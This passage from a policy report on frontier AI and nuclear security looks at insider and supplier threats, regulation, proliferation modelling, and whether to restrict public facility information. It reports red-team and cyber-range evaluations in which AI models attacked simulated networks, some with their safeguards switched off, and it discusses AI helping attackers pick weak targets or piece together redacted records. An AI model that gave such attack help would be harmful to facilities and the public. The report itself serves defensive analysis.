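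The Inspector General's auditors judged the NRC's inspection programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive" because of how the NRC trains inspectors, learns from past inspections and keeps in touch with industry. That judgement is not evidence that a plant would withstand an AI-assisted attack. Inspections have identified hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, but the NRC has only 24 qualified cyber security inspectors. They have about three years' experience on average, and eight have less than one.

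### Insiders

An insider already has permission to pass some barriers and may know where the others are weak. NTI reports that insiders were involved in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage for which details are known. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium then expanded surveillance and the use of rules requiring two or three people to be present together.

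Case Lackner and Kara expect models to help outsiders recruit insiders, for instance by tailoring an approach to someone in a key job. A model might also help an insider understand parts of the plant outside their own work. Limiting what each employee learns would then give less protection than it does now. Rules that require employees to work in pairs should remain more effective because they do not depend on keeping employees ignorant. They fail mainly when the two people conspire or one stops paying attention.

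Insider-threat programmes need both the state and the operator. Police and intelligence services hold the records needed for background checks, while the operator decides who may enter which area and is best placed to notice a change in someone's behaviour. The regulator can require both to do their part. More than 30 countries have endorsed a joint statement committing them to such programmes, and NTI wants the IAEA to recommend them to every state with nuclear material or facilities. NTI also suggests that programmes be documented, regularly reviewed and proportionate to the risk.

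A programme also depends on colleagues being willing to report concerns. NTI cites a guard at a US nuclear security site who reported being sexually assaulted during training and later reported reprisals for speaking out. Employees who expect to be punished for a complaint are unlikely to report a suspicious colleague, and software that looks for unusual behaviour would only partly replace their reports.

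### Suppliers and deceived staff

Operators buy equipment, software and maintenance from companies that may know a plant's systems in detail. Case Lackner and Kara warn that a model could help an attacker pose as a trusted supplier or work out which companies provide a critical component. Convincing documents and fluent technical correspondence are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that a supplier is genuine.

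An operator can confirm a supplier's identity through a contact it already knows, test equipment before installing it, and limit what each supplier can see. It can extend these measures to subcontractors through its purchasing contracts. The regulator can make these measures compulsory. Only a government is likely to know that a foreign intelligence service controls a supplier, so the operator also needs a way to receive such warnings from the government.

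Attackers can deceive staff in much the same way through "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving away information or access, often with a false email. Models make it easy to write a different, plausible message for every employee, so telling staff to look for clumsy language no longer helps much. Case Lackner and Kara recommend using AI to detect such emails, along with insider-threat training that covers manipulation by chatbots.

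Verification procedures are likely to be more reliable than trying to detect fakes. If staff must confirm an unusual request by calling a number already on file, an attacker cannot succeed just by imitating a manager's writing perfectly. Staff can also check a suspicious reading against an independent instrument before acting on it. These procedures are mostly the responsibility of the facility's operator, which can introduce them without waiting for a new regulation.

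### The design basis threat

An operator cannot defend against every imaginable attack, so the state has to decide what it can reasonably require. Intelligence and security bodies assess who might attack and with what abilities. The regulator or another state authority turns this assessment into a design basis threat, and the operator has to show that its defences can meet it. The state remains responsible for larger threats, such as an attack by another country's armed forces.

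AI could make some of the assumptions in a design basis threat out of date. The state might assume that a small group has weapons and determination but little engineering knowledge, and a capable model could provide some of that knowledge. The state needs to revise the abilities it assumes, such as how well the group plans, how much it knows about the site and how skilled it is with computers, because an operator would not know what to build if the state only added the words "and may use AI".

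NTI proposes that all nuclear power plants and Category I material should have protection against at least a baseline threat. That threat would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, and cooperation between the insider and the outsiders. It would also include cyber-attacks, drones, and "plausible but not yet demonstrated" abilities and tactics.

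Including undemonstrated abilities makes sense for AI, because the first clear demonstration might be an attack. However, the word "plausible" could justify almost any expense unless the state ties it to evidence about what models can do. NTI also wants states to analyse threats continuously, tell operators promptly about changes and check how they respond. For AI, these steps may matter more than the exact wording of the baseline, since a baseline that officials review every few years could miss several generations of models.

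Drone attacks show why a state should plan for AI-enabled threats together with other threats. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) cites a BBC report that three drones entered the United Arab Emirates in May. Air defences intercepted two, and the third set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant. Radiation levels remained normal. Reliable backup power and faster detection would help against such an attack whether or not AI was involved.

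### The revision of the IAEA's recommendations

The main international guidance on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, dates from 2011, and the IAEA is now preparing Revision 6. Although the document contains only recommendations, many countries refer to it in their own laws, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group use it as a standard for certain exports.

The IAEA began reviewing the text in 2019 and held three meetings with more than 100 participants from over 60 countries. The review ended in 2020 with a call for a "limited" revision. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2024) has the timetable:

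| Stage | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Drafting | January 2025 to February 2027 |
| First review by the IAEA's committees | June 2027 |
| Comments from member states | July to October 2027 |
| Second review and approval of the draft | June 2028 |
| Publication | Second quarter of 2029 |

A status page from GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, lists *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* at Step 5, the drafting stage. WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport, reported in 2025 that three related top-level documents were at the same stage. Under the IAEA's timetable, states will not receive a draft for formal comment before July 2027.

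The plan covers several subjects that bear on AI: information and computer security, insiders, emerging threats, and new technologies that could strengthen security. But the IAEA wants to keep the document "technology-neutral" and to limit most changes to adding or editing single sentences and paragraphs. Keeping the text stable helps countries that cite it in their laws. A general requirement may also last longer than one written for the AI models of 2026.

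NTI's February 2026 proposals partly fit the IAEA's plan. NTI has drafted new wording on insider programmes, continuous threat analysis and performance testing. It would also mention computer security throughout the text, since a separate chapter might make the subject look optional. Other proposals go beyond the plan. NTI wants states to keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible, a subject that no version of the recommendations has addressed.

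Consolidating nuclear material at fewer sites is an unusually strong measure against AI-assisted theft, because a model cannot help anyone steal material from a site that no longer has any. Closing a site also saves the cost of guarding it. In May 2026 the IAEA announced that 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had been moved from an old research reactor in Venezuela to the United States. Consolidation does less against sabotage, since power reactors cannot be moved.

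NTI and the VCDNP agree on much of this, but their views are not independent. NTI based its paper partly on its own *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), which Case Lackner wrote, and credits her with helping to launch the effort. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if they had studied the question separately.

More detailed guidance may arrive sooner. GRS's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* lists a revised guide on that subject at Step 12, the last stage before publication. But in October 2025 reviewers were still commenting on the plan for IAEA's *Computer Security of Operational Technologies and Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2025), which deals more directly with the systems that keep a reactor safe.

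### What national regulators have done since April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger cyber abilities than its predecessors. Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about it on 21 April. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) called the rapid increase in AI capability an "urgent challenge".

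There is no clear public evidence that a nuclear regulator has changed its security requirements because of the new models. Regulators often send threat information to operators in confidence, so they may have acted without announcing it. Most of the publicly known measures were introduced for other reasons.

Türkiye issued new cyber security rules for nuclear facilities, which the press reported on 5 May. The rules came so soon after Anthropic's announcement that officials had probably drafted most of them before it. The following week, more than 500 experts attended an IAEA conference in Vienna on computer security, which included AI among its subjects. In July Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published its plan for the year, which includes a "strategic AI blueprint" for its own use of AI. The British risk register that Pashby reported on that month imposes no requirements on operators.

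The United States is making the largest changes, though they began for a different reason. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. In June 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which it said would replace prescriptive requirements with a "performance-based framework" focused on credible risks and suited to new reactors. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include a revised guide to cyber security programmes for power reactors.

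The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposed changes would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their defences to save money. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

A performance-based rule could suit AI well. It requires a plant to be able to stop an attack, so an operator could respond to a new AI model without waiting for the regulator to add an item to a checklist. But regulators need frequent, demanding tests to check that the plant can stop one. The NRC is reducing its cyber security inspections at each plant from one every two years to one every three, or from 27 to 19 a year nationally, and shrinking the inspection team from four people to three. Since July 2025, inspectors have done only the minimum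 required while the agency rewrites its procedures.

The latest inspection totals don't show whether security at plants has improved. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections of all kinds in 2025, 10 per cent fewer than the 180 the year before, while the number of findings fell by 48 per cent to 64. The drop in inspections cannot explain most of that fall. Plants may have improved, particularly in cyber security, where findings fell considerably, but less thorough inspections would also produce fewer findings.

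*NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, February 2026) reported that the agency had also dropped three planned security rules, one dating from 2007, partly because its priorities had changed. These decisions matter more if the nuclear sector, rather than AI companies, is to be mainly responsible for preventing AI-assisted attacks.

### Regulation is slower than AI

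The IAEA expects its review to take ten years from start to publication, whereas Anthropic released a public Mythos-class model less than three months after its restricted one. Under the new US inspection cycle, a plant that passes a full cyber security inspection early in 2026 may not have another until 2029, and the paperwork for an inspection begins 120 days before the visit.

Supporters reply that operators can change procedures, run exercises and isolate equipment under existing rules, without waiting for new regulations. Ofcom's letter shows that a regulator can also alert a whole industry within weeks. General duties, such as protecting a system against the current threat, still apply when a new model appears.

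This answer works best for physical protection. A barrier's resistance and a guard force's travel time do not change when someone releases a new AI model, although an attacker may plan around them better. Computer security is more exposed, because new models can directly improve the attacker's tools. It would be sensible to keep the permanent rules general and give regulators a quick way to issue AI-related warnings, with a deadline for operators to respond.

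Speed also depends on how early nuclear specialists learn what a new model can do. A developer that gives selected companies early access to a model so they can fix their software could include nuclear operators and regulators. The informal contacts that Case Lackner and Kara recommend would help, but they depend on personal goodwill, and operators can plan more easily around scheduled briefings.

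### States differ in what they can do

Nuclear security depends on the quality of the organisations that provide it. NTI expects that countries starting nuclear power programmes may lack experienced regulators and an established security culture. Only about one-third of countries with nuclear material or facilities have requested the IAEA's main peer review of physical protection in the past five years. NTI (2025) also reported that, with a few exceptions, countries were reducing their funding for nuclear security, and that most of the joint commitments from the 2010–2016 nuclear security summits were dormant.

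Weak sites become more dangerous if AI helps attackers find them. If nine of ten sites would each stop 90 per cent of attacks and the tenth only 50 per cent, attackers who chose at random would succeed 14 per cent of the time, but attackers who could identify the weak site would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Raising the nine strong sites to 95 per cent would cut the random attackers' chance to 9.5 per cent but leave the informed attackers' chance at 50 per cent. Case Lackner and Kara think that choosing a suitably weak target is one of the main things models could help attackers do, so uneven protection is a serious problem for their conclusion.

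The usual remedy is to help the weakest sites first. The IAEA offers guidance, training and peer reviews, and was preparing a new nuclear security plan for 2026 to 2029 (IAEA, 2025). Countries can also remove material they no longer need, which requires less long-term expertise than guarding it for decades.

These measures depend on governments accepting help and others paying for it, since no international body can order a state to improve its guard force. An AI safeguard applies to a model's users wherever their target is, so a developer that stops someone from planning an attack protects a poorly guarded site as much as a well-guarded one. This is a good reason to keep AI safeguards even if nuclear security provides most of the protection.

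### New reactors depend more on digital systems

Several companies are developing small modular reactors, which they would build largely in factories and could install in places unsuitable for a large plant. Some designs rely on remote operation, with fewer people on site. NRC's *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, a presentation by the agency's cyber security staff, warns that remote access and autonomous operation could undermine defences built around a secure perimeter. An operator cannot fully isolate a control system that it needs to access remotely.

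Location affects physical protection too. Police or military units may take longer to reach a remote reactor, so the site needs to be able to delay attackers for longer. A reactor near a city may get help sooner, but an attack could harm more people. NTI wants states to consider these differences when they approve a site, before the operator has to work around them.

Some new reactor designs will use high-assay low-enriched uranium, which has more uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel but stays below the 20 per cent threshold for Category I. NTI recommends studying how attractive it would be to a thief in different forms and quantities. The US government also plans to offer private companies weapons-grade plutonium from old warheads for reactor fuel. If the plan goes ahead, companies that have never held such material will need some of the strictest security measures.

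Supporters of this approach also see the new reactors as an opportunity, because designers can build barriers and separate systems into them more cheaply than operators can add them to an existing plant. NRC staff have studied "zero-trust" architecture, in which a system checks each user and device instead of trusting everything inside a perimeter. This could limit the damage if an attacker gets past the outer defences, but it adds software that operators have to maintain and inspectors have to understand.

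For some functions, the safest choice may be to leave out the remote connection. Designers can weigh the savings from remote control against the extra exposure, and can include a separate way to shut down the reactor that no network can reach. Regulators have the most influence over these choices before they license a design, when changing it is still fairly cheap.

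## How much frontier AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Extra guards and barriers protect a facility against any attacker, but a classifier for weapons knowledge is worth having only if the model could otherwise help someone build a weapon. The less a model adds to an attacker's abilities, the weaker the case for nuclear-specific AI safeguards. If models help mainly with hacking and planning, general AI safeguards and security at the facilities will matter more than filters on weapons knowledge.

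A plot has to succeed at every stage, so people who agree that a model helps with planning can still disagree about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of choosing a suitable target, a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If a model triples the chance of a workable plan, the overall chance rises to 3 in 1,000. But even perfect target selection and planning could not raise it above 1 in 100 if the chance of carrying out the plan stayed at 1 per cent.

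The uplift looks large as a ratio but small in absolute terms. The example also leaves out that a better plan may make the attack easier to carry out, and that a model may encourage more groups to try. If ten times as many groups tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise tenfold even if no group became more capable.

### Khlaaf's criticism of the nuclear classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that a model would help much in making a weapon. The AI Now Institute reports that she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic's classifier has nothing to protect.

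Anthropic gave its reasons for the classifier in August 2025, before Khlaaf's criticism. It called nuclear technology "inherently dual-use", since the physics behind power reactors can also be misused for weapons, and said more capable models might provide dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, a capable model could be dangerous even if no secrets had leaked into its training data, because it might work out some of this knowledge from open science.

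Khlaaf is right that a model cannot recall a document it never saw. Her argument is weaker against a model that can work things out or combine public facts in a way nobody has published. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) note that the case for treating training data as a hard limit is weakening, because large models have produced new proofs and algorithmic shortcuts. However, success in mathematics is only indirect evidence about weapons, because a model can check a proof or a piece of code as it works, but would find it much harder to check a weapon design without secret data or experiments.

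The NNSA's year of red teaming probably produced better evidence. Its specialists know whether Claude's answers contained anything that a weapon-maker could not easily find elsewhere, but the results are secret. The agency's decision to supply risk indicators suggests that it saw some danger, though it might have supplied them only as a precaution against later models.

Khlaaf made a related complaint about a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release. The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her objection that Anthropic did not report false-positive rates or compare the model with existing automated security tools, and that withholding the model made it harder for experts to check the company's claims. Government testers have since published their own results for cybersecurity, but nobody outside the companies has done so for nuclear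 weapons.

### AI as an accelerant of existing threats

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) takes a position between Khlaaf's and that of people who expect new kinds of nuclear threat. It describes frontier AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats to facilities. The experts the Forum consulted named three AI abilities that could in theory weaken existing protection: combining scattered information to find vulnerabilities, developing complex attack plans, and deceiving people or systems. The Forum thinks physical barriers and mature security arrangements make the nuclear field less exposed than biology or cybersecurity, but it calls its findings preliminary.

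Case Lackner and Kara likewise expect models to speed up the search for a weak target rather than create new modes of attack. Both documents came out of the same workshops, so they don't independently confirm each other. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), provides more independent support, although it is about cyber threats in general. The NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

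"Accelerant" describes the kind of change but not its size. A tool that let a thousand people do what only ten could do before would greatly increase the risk without creating a new threat. Khlaaf's supporters could therefore accept the word while thinking the acceleration is trivial, and someone very worried about AI could accept it too.

Some workshop participants doubted that the acceleration was large, because the latest models are not the only tools that can sift through large amounts of data quickly. Measuring what frontier AI adds therefore requires comparing its users with people who have a search engine and older software, as well as with people who have nothing. Recent evidence also gives some reason for caution. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates, but that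 nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyber-attacks. However, the most capable models had appeared only months earlier, and developers had restricted access to some of them.

### Easier proliferation for states

Allison and Herzog write about governments that might build nuclear weapons in secret. Their article appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025 and as a preprint that December, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

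International inspectors and intelligence agencies have usually had a good chance of discovering a secret nuclear weapons programme, because making nuclear material takes large, visible plants. The need for skilled staff has also constrained these programmes. Allison and Herzog think AI could replace some of those staff and pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally learn by doing. Companies already train models in mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, which are also useful in weapons work, so nobody needs to build a model specifically for that purpose. Detection methods, by contrast, have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis.

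States would probably gain more from frontier AI than terrorist groups. A state with its own nuclear industry may already have equipment and a route to material, so a lack of expertise is a larger part of what holds it back. Allison and Herzog acknowledge Montgomery's objection that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

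To explore the consequences, they compare two invented indices:

relative advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Detection starts at 50 and evasion at 20. Evasion grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits set by materials and physics. In the basic scenarios, detection rises to 55 in the third year and 59 in the seventh. A secret programme has about an 89 per cent chance of discovery when detection leads by five points, and about a 21 per cent chance when it trails by five. The chance never falls below 10 per cent.

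Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 0.05 attempts a year in total. They then vary the rate of improvement in technologies that aid evasion. In some versions, they add three large, early improvements in detection. In others, attempts become up to four times as frequent when evasion is far ahead of detection.

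| Scenario | Doubling time of evasion technology | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With large, early improvements in detection | With more attempts when evasion is far ahead | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

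An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance.

The basic results can be reproduced almost exactly by multiplying the yearly rate of undetected attempts by the number of years evasion leads. Once evasion is clearly ahead, undetected attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045 a year. Evasion leads for about 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 of the ten years in the three scenarios, which gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when evasion takes the lead, which is determined by the chosen starting values and growth rates. The web page for Allison and Herzog's simulation, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), describes it as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

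The fastest scenario takes its seven-month doubling time from the growth of some AI capabilities. AI's cyber capabilities have grown faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But hiding a weapons programme does not get easier at the same rate, because the programme still needs buildings, equipment and material.

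The article also overstates one benefit of better detection. It says that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In the model's equation, this change would lower the chance of escaping discovery only from 90 to 85 per cent, a reduction of about 6 per cent.

The article is useful mainly for its argument that the pace of AI affects which policies are worth pursuing. Better detection removes nearly all the risk in the slow scenario and almost none in the fast one. In the fast scenario, Allison and Herzog would rely more on export controls, restrictions on model weights and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons. Even if they are right, their case gives little reason to put a classifier on a commercial service, because a government could run an open-weight model on its own computers or train its own model.

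### Target selection, planning and execution

For theft and sabotage, the best available framework is Case Lackner and Kara's division of an attack into three phases: target selection, planning and execution. Planning includes acquiring the necessary skills, whether by learning, buying or automating them. Workshop participants generally expected models to help most with target selection and planning, the phases that depend most on gathering and processing information.

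The argument that frontier AI would help attackers select targets is convincing, but there is little direct evidence for it. Current models can read and combine many technical documents, and Case Lackner and Kara note that the public record on civilian nuclear facilities is too large and technical for most attackers to make sense of without a machine's help. Less capable groups might therefore gain the most, since a state intelligence service could already assign analysts to the work. No published experiment has tested whether people with a frontier model choose weaker targets than people with ordinary search tools.

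Some evidence about planning comes from outside the nuclear field. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to imitate cyber-attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took them far less time than it would have without Claude. It shows that a model can speed up specialists who can recognise its mistakes. A novice might follow a confident but wrong answer, and could not discover the error by rehearsing a physical attack at the real site. A model's errors would do less harm to a plan for a cyber-attack, because the attacker can often try again.

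The nuclear field's advantage is greatest at the execution stage. Case Lackner and Kara judge that an attacker would probably need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities, and a language model cannot get anyone past an armed guard. It might still write attack code or produce false data to mislead staff.

Industrial systems are further protected because an attacker who gets into one may not know how to cause serious damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (August 2026) reported that attackers who reach industrial machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

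Models may already be eroding the protection that comes from attackers' ignorance of industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries. The simulation is a cyber range, an artificial network built for testing attacks, so success there does not mean that the model could damage a particular plant. But the result makes it risky to assume that this ignorance will keep stopping attackers.

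### Nuclear tests in the model reports of 2026

Developers' reports contain very little about nuclear uplift. One of Anthropic's covers nuclear risk in a single paragraph and another has no section on nuclear tests, while OpenAI has no published nuclear threshold. There are no published test scores for theft, sabotage or radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

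Research by others follows the same pattern. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that developers' reports and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, but it does not list nuclear attacks. AISI names cyber, chemistry and biology among the subjects of its published research, which covers more than 30 frontier systems.

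The silence has at least three possible explanations, and outsiders cannot tell which applies. Developers may have concluded that nuclear uplift matters little because attackers lack nuclear material. They may lack the information to test for it. Or a government may have tested the models and kept the results secret, as the NNSA did with Claude. Secrecy explains the lack of detail about weapons, but testing general planning with an invented facility would not require classified weapons information.

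### The cyber test of December 2026

The best measurements of uplift come from cybersecurity, where testers can check whether a model can successfully attack a simulated network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. At the time, AISI "[could not] say for sure" whether the model could defeat well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

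AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run.

AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, so they had to discover weaknesses the testers did not know about. The network had stronger security controls than the April one, and security specialists had reviewed its design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended.

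*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

OpenAI's "Critical" category includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating.

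A well-run nuclear plant differs from Zero Energy in several ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Zero Energy | Critical systems at an isolated, defended plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The model begins with access to the network | The attacker first has to cross the separation from outside networks |
| Defenders | None active | Staff watch for intrusions and can respond |
| Target | A company's computer network | Control equipment that operates a physical process |
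| What counts as success | Taking over the network | Defeating several safety measures, some of them physical |

The first row describes good practice and may not hold everywhere. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) warns that control systems and office networks at modern nuclear facilities are becoming more connected. AISI's result becomes more relevant as these connections increase.

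Even at a plant with fully isolated control systems, the office network probably resembles Zero Energy quite closely. An attacker who stole drawings, staff records or suppliers' letters from it could plan a physical attack much better than someone with only public documents. The December result may therefore matter more for planning than for execution, because a model that cannot reach a reactor's controls might still obtain information that the plant's operator keeps secret.

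### Whether the result changes the January assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's central judgement still looks sound. Breaking into computers is an old threat, so a model that does it cheaply is what the Forum calls an accelerant. The December test did not show that AI makes it easier to carry nuclear material past guards.

The result means that cyber-attack should have more weight than it does in the January update, which treats it mainly as a part of planning and execution, alongside the analysis of public information. A model that can break into a hardened network for less than $200 gives a group without skilled hackers an ability that a search engine could not. This also weakens the workshop participants' doubt about novel uplift, at least for cyber-attack, because older data tools did not find and exploit unknown weaknesses on their own.

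Operators need to know what the newest models can do in order to test a facility properly. This qualifies the Forum's suggestion that it might be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening facilities than on the capabilities of models. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a facility that tested its defences against the older model could have drawn the wrong conclusion. In response to the December result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

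How soon this affects real attackers depends on which models they can access. The public versions of the Astra models have cyber safeguards, which AISI's test did not measure, but someone could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model of similar ability. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. If the lag stays under ten months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear during 2027. AISI cautions, however, that its findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in frontier ability.

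For nuclear facilities, the best-supported kind of uplift is help with cyberattacks, and no filter on weapons knowledge would reduce it. General cyber safeguards on the models, limits on access to the most capable models, and the facilities' own computer security all address it directly.

### Missing measurements

The most useful missing experiment is a controlled comparison of people planning an attack with and without AI. Researchers could invent a facility, write realistic public documents about it, and randomly assign teams to work with ordinary internet access, with internet access plus older search and data-analysis software, or with a frontier model. Nuclear security specialists would then score the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Comparing the second and third groups would test the claim that earlier tools could do the same work.

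Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose specialists would judge 20 per cent of the plans workable without a frontier model and 40 per cent with one. Researchers would need about 80 teams in each group, or 240 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers could recruit enough students, but students might not resemble a determined criminal group. People with relevant experience are scarce, and few institutions would want to train hundreds of volunteers to plan attacks on nuclear facilities.

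Testing an AI model on an invented facility avoids exposing a real one, but if the researchers leave out the awkward details of a real site, the model may look more useful to an attacker than it is. If they use a real site's details, only people with clearances can take part, and the site's operator may reasonably refuse. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed tests that use no sensitive or classified information, but it has not published any.

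Two narrower measurements would be easier. AISI or a national laboratory could build a cyber range with isolated control systems, active defenders and a realistic industrial process, then test current models against it with the models' safeguards on and off. A company with access to nuclear specialists could run a trial like Anthropic's biology trial, but on general nuclear planning.

Publishing a finding of large uplift could help criminals choose which model to use and for what, while publishing a finding of no uplift might lead operators to relax just before a better model came out. The organisers could reduce the first risk by publishing only the size of the difference between the groups and keeping the plans and scoring guide secret. They would also have to name the models and the date of the test, because a result from GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra.

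## Whether to restrict public information about nuclear facilities

If frontier models mainly help attackers choose a target and plan, much of that help will come from public documents. Regulators publish licence applications, governments publish environmental reviews of proposed plants, and courts publish evidence from disputes about both. These records let people who live near a proposed plant check its safety and object before it is built. Case Lackner and Kara worry that a model could help an attacker by combining such records and "filling in" redactions, the passages that officials remove before releasing a document.

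For decades the size of the public record gave some protection. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that openness posed less risk when people had to request documents and combine them by hand. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, said in late 2001 that its online library held more than 125,000 public documents. That makes about 7.8 billion possible pairs, more than an attacker or the regulator could have compared. A current model does not need to compare them all, because it can search for the documents on one subject and read those.

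Under the "mosaic" theory, which long predates language models, a US agency may withhold information that is harmless alone but harmful in combination. Cyr and Reyes (2005), in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, cite a case in which a court let the customs service withhold data on cargo inspections at seaports, because someone could combine them with other known data to evade the law. Cyr and Reyes understood that agencies used the theory sparingly.

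### Limiting what models may combine

The Frontier Model Forum says that AI companies could limit the information that models collate and process, or the nuclear sector could limit the sensitive information it publishes.

An AI company has trouble recognising a sensitive inference. Suppose a model infers from several public documents where a piece of equipment probably is. The company cannot tell whether this is common knowledge, a wrong guess or a detail that the operator has kept secret for years. Even the operator may misjudge how sensitive a detail is. The IAEA warns in the draft of its new information-security guide, hosted by GRS, that an operator may see little value in the configuration of a control system, although an adversary could find a weakness in it.

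Operators could tell the developer which details are sensitive, but the list would have to be kept secret because even one plant's list would show attackers what to look for. A combined list for many plants would be much more useful to them. The IAEA draft notes that a large collection of sensitive information may need stricter protection than its separate parts. Every AI company that received the list would need secure computers and vetted staff to hold it. A model that refused only when it had correctly inferred a sensitive detail would also confirm that detail by refusing.

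Developers can restrict general categories of information with little or no access to secrets, as the NNSA's shareable risk indicators allow for weapons. For example, a developer could train its models not to estimate the detailed layout or current security arrangements of any nuclear site, whether or not the estimate would be right. This would hinder some safety researchers and journalists, and users could remove the restriction from open-weight models, so it can only supplement decisions about what to publish.

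### Who decides what becomes public

Legislators set the basic rules. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Cyr and Reyes noted in 2005 that Congress had not changed the exemptions since September 2001, although the NRC had become more cautious. US law also requires the NRC to withhold some information, including classified information and "Safeguards Information", which covers certain unclassified details of how a site is protected.

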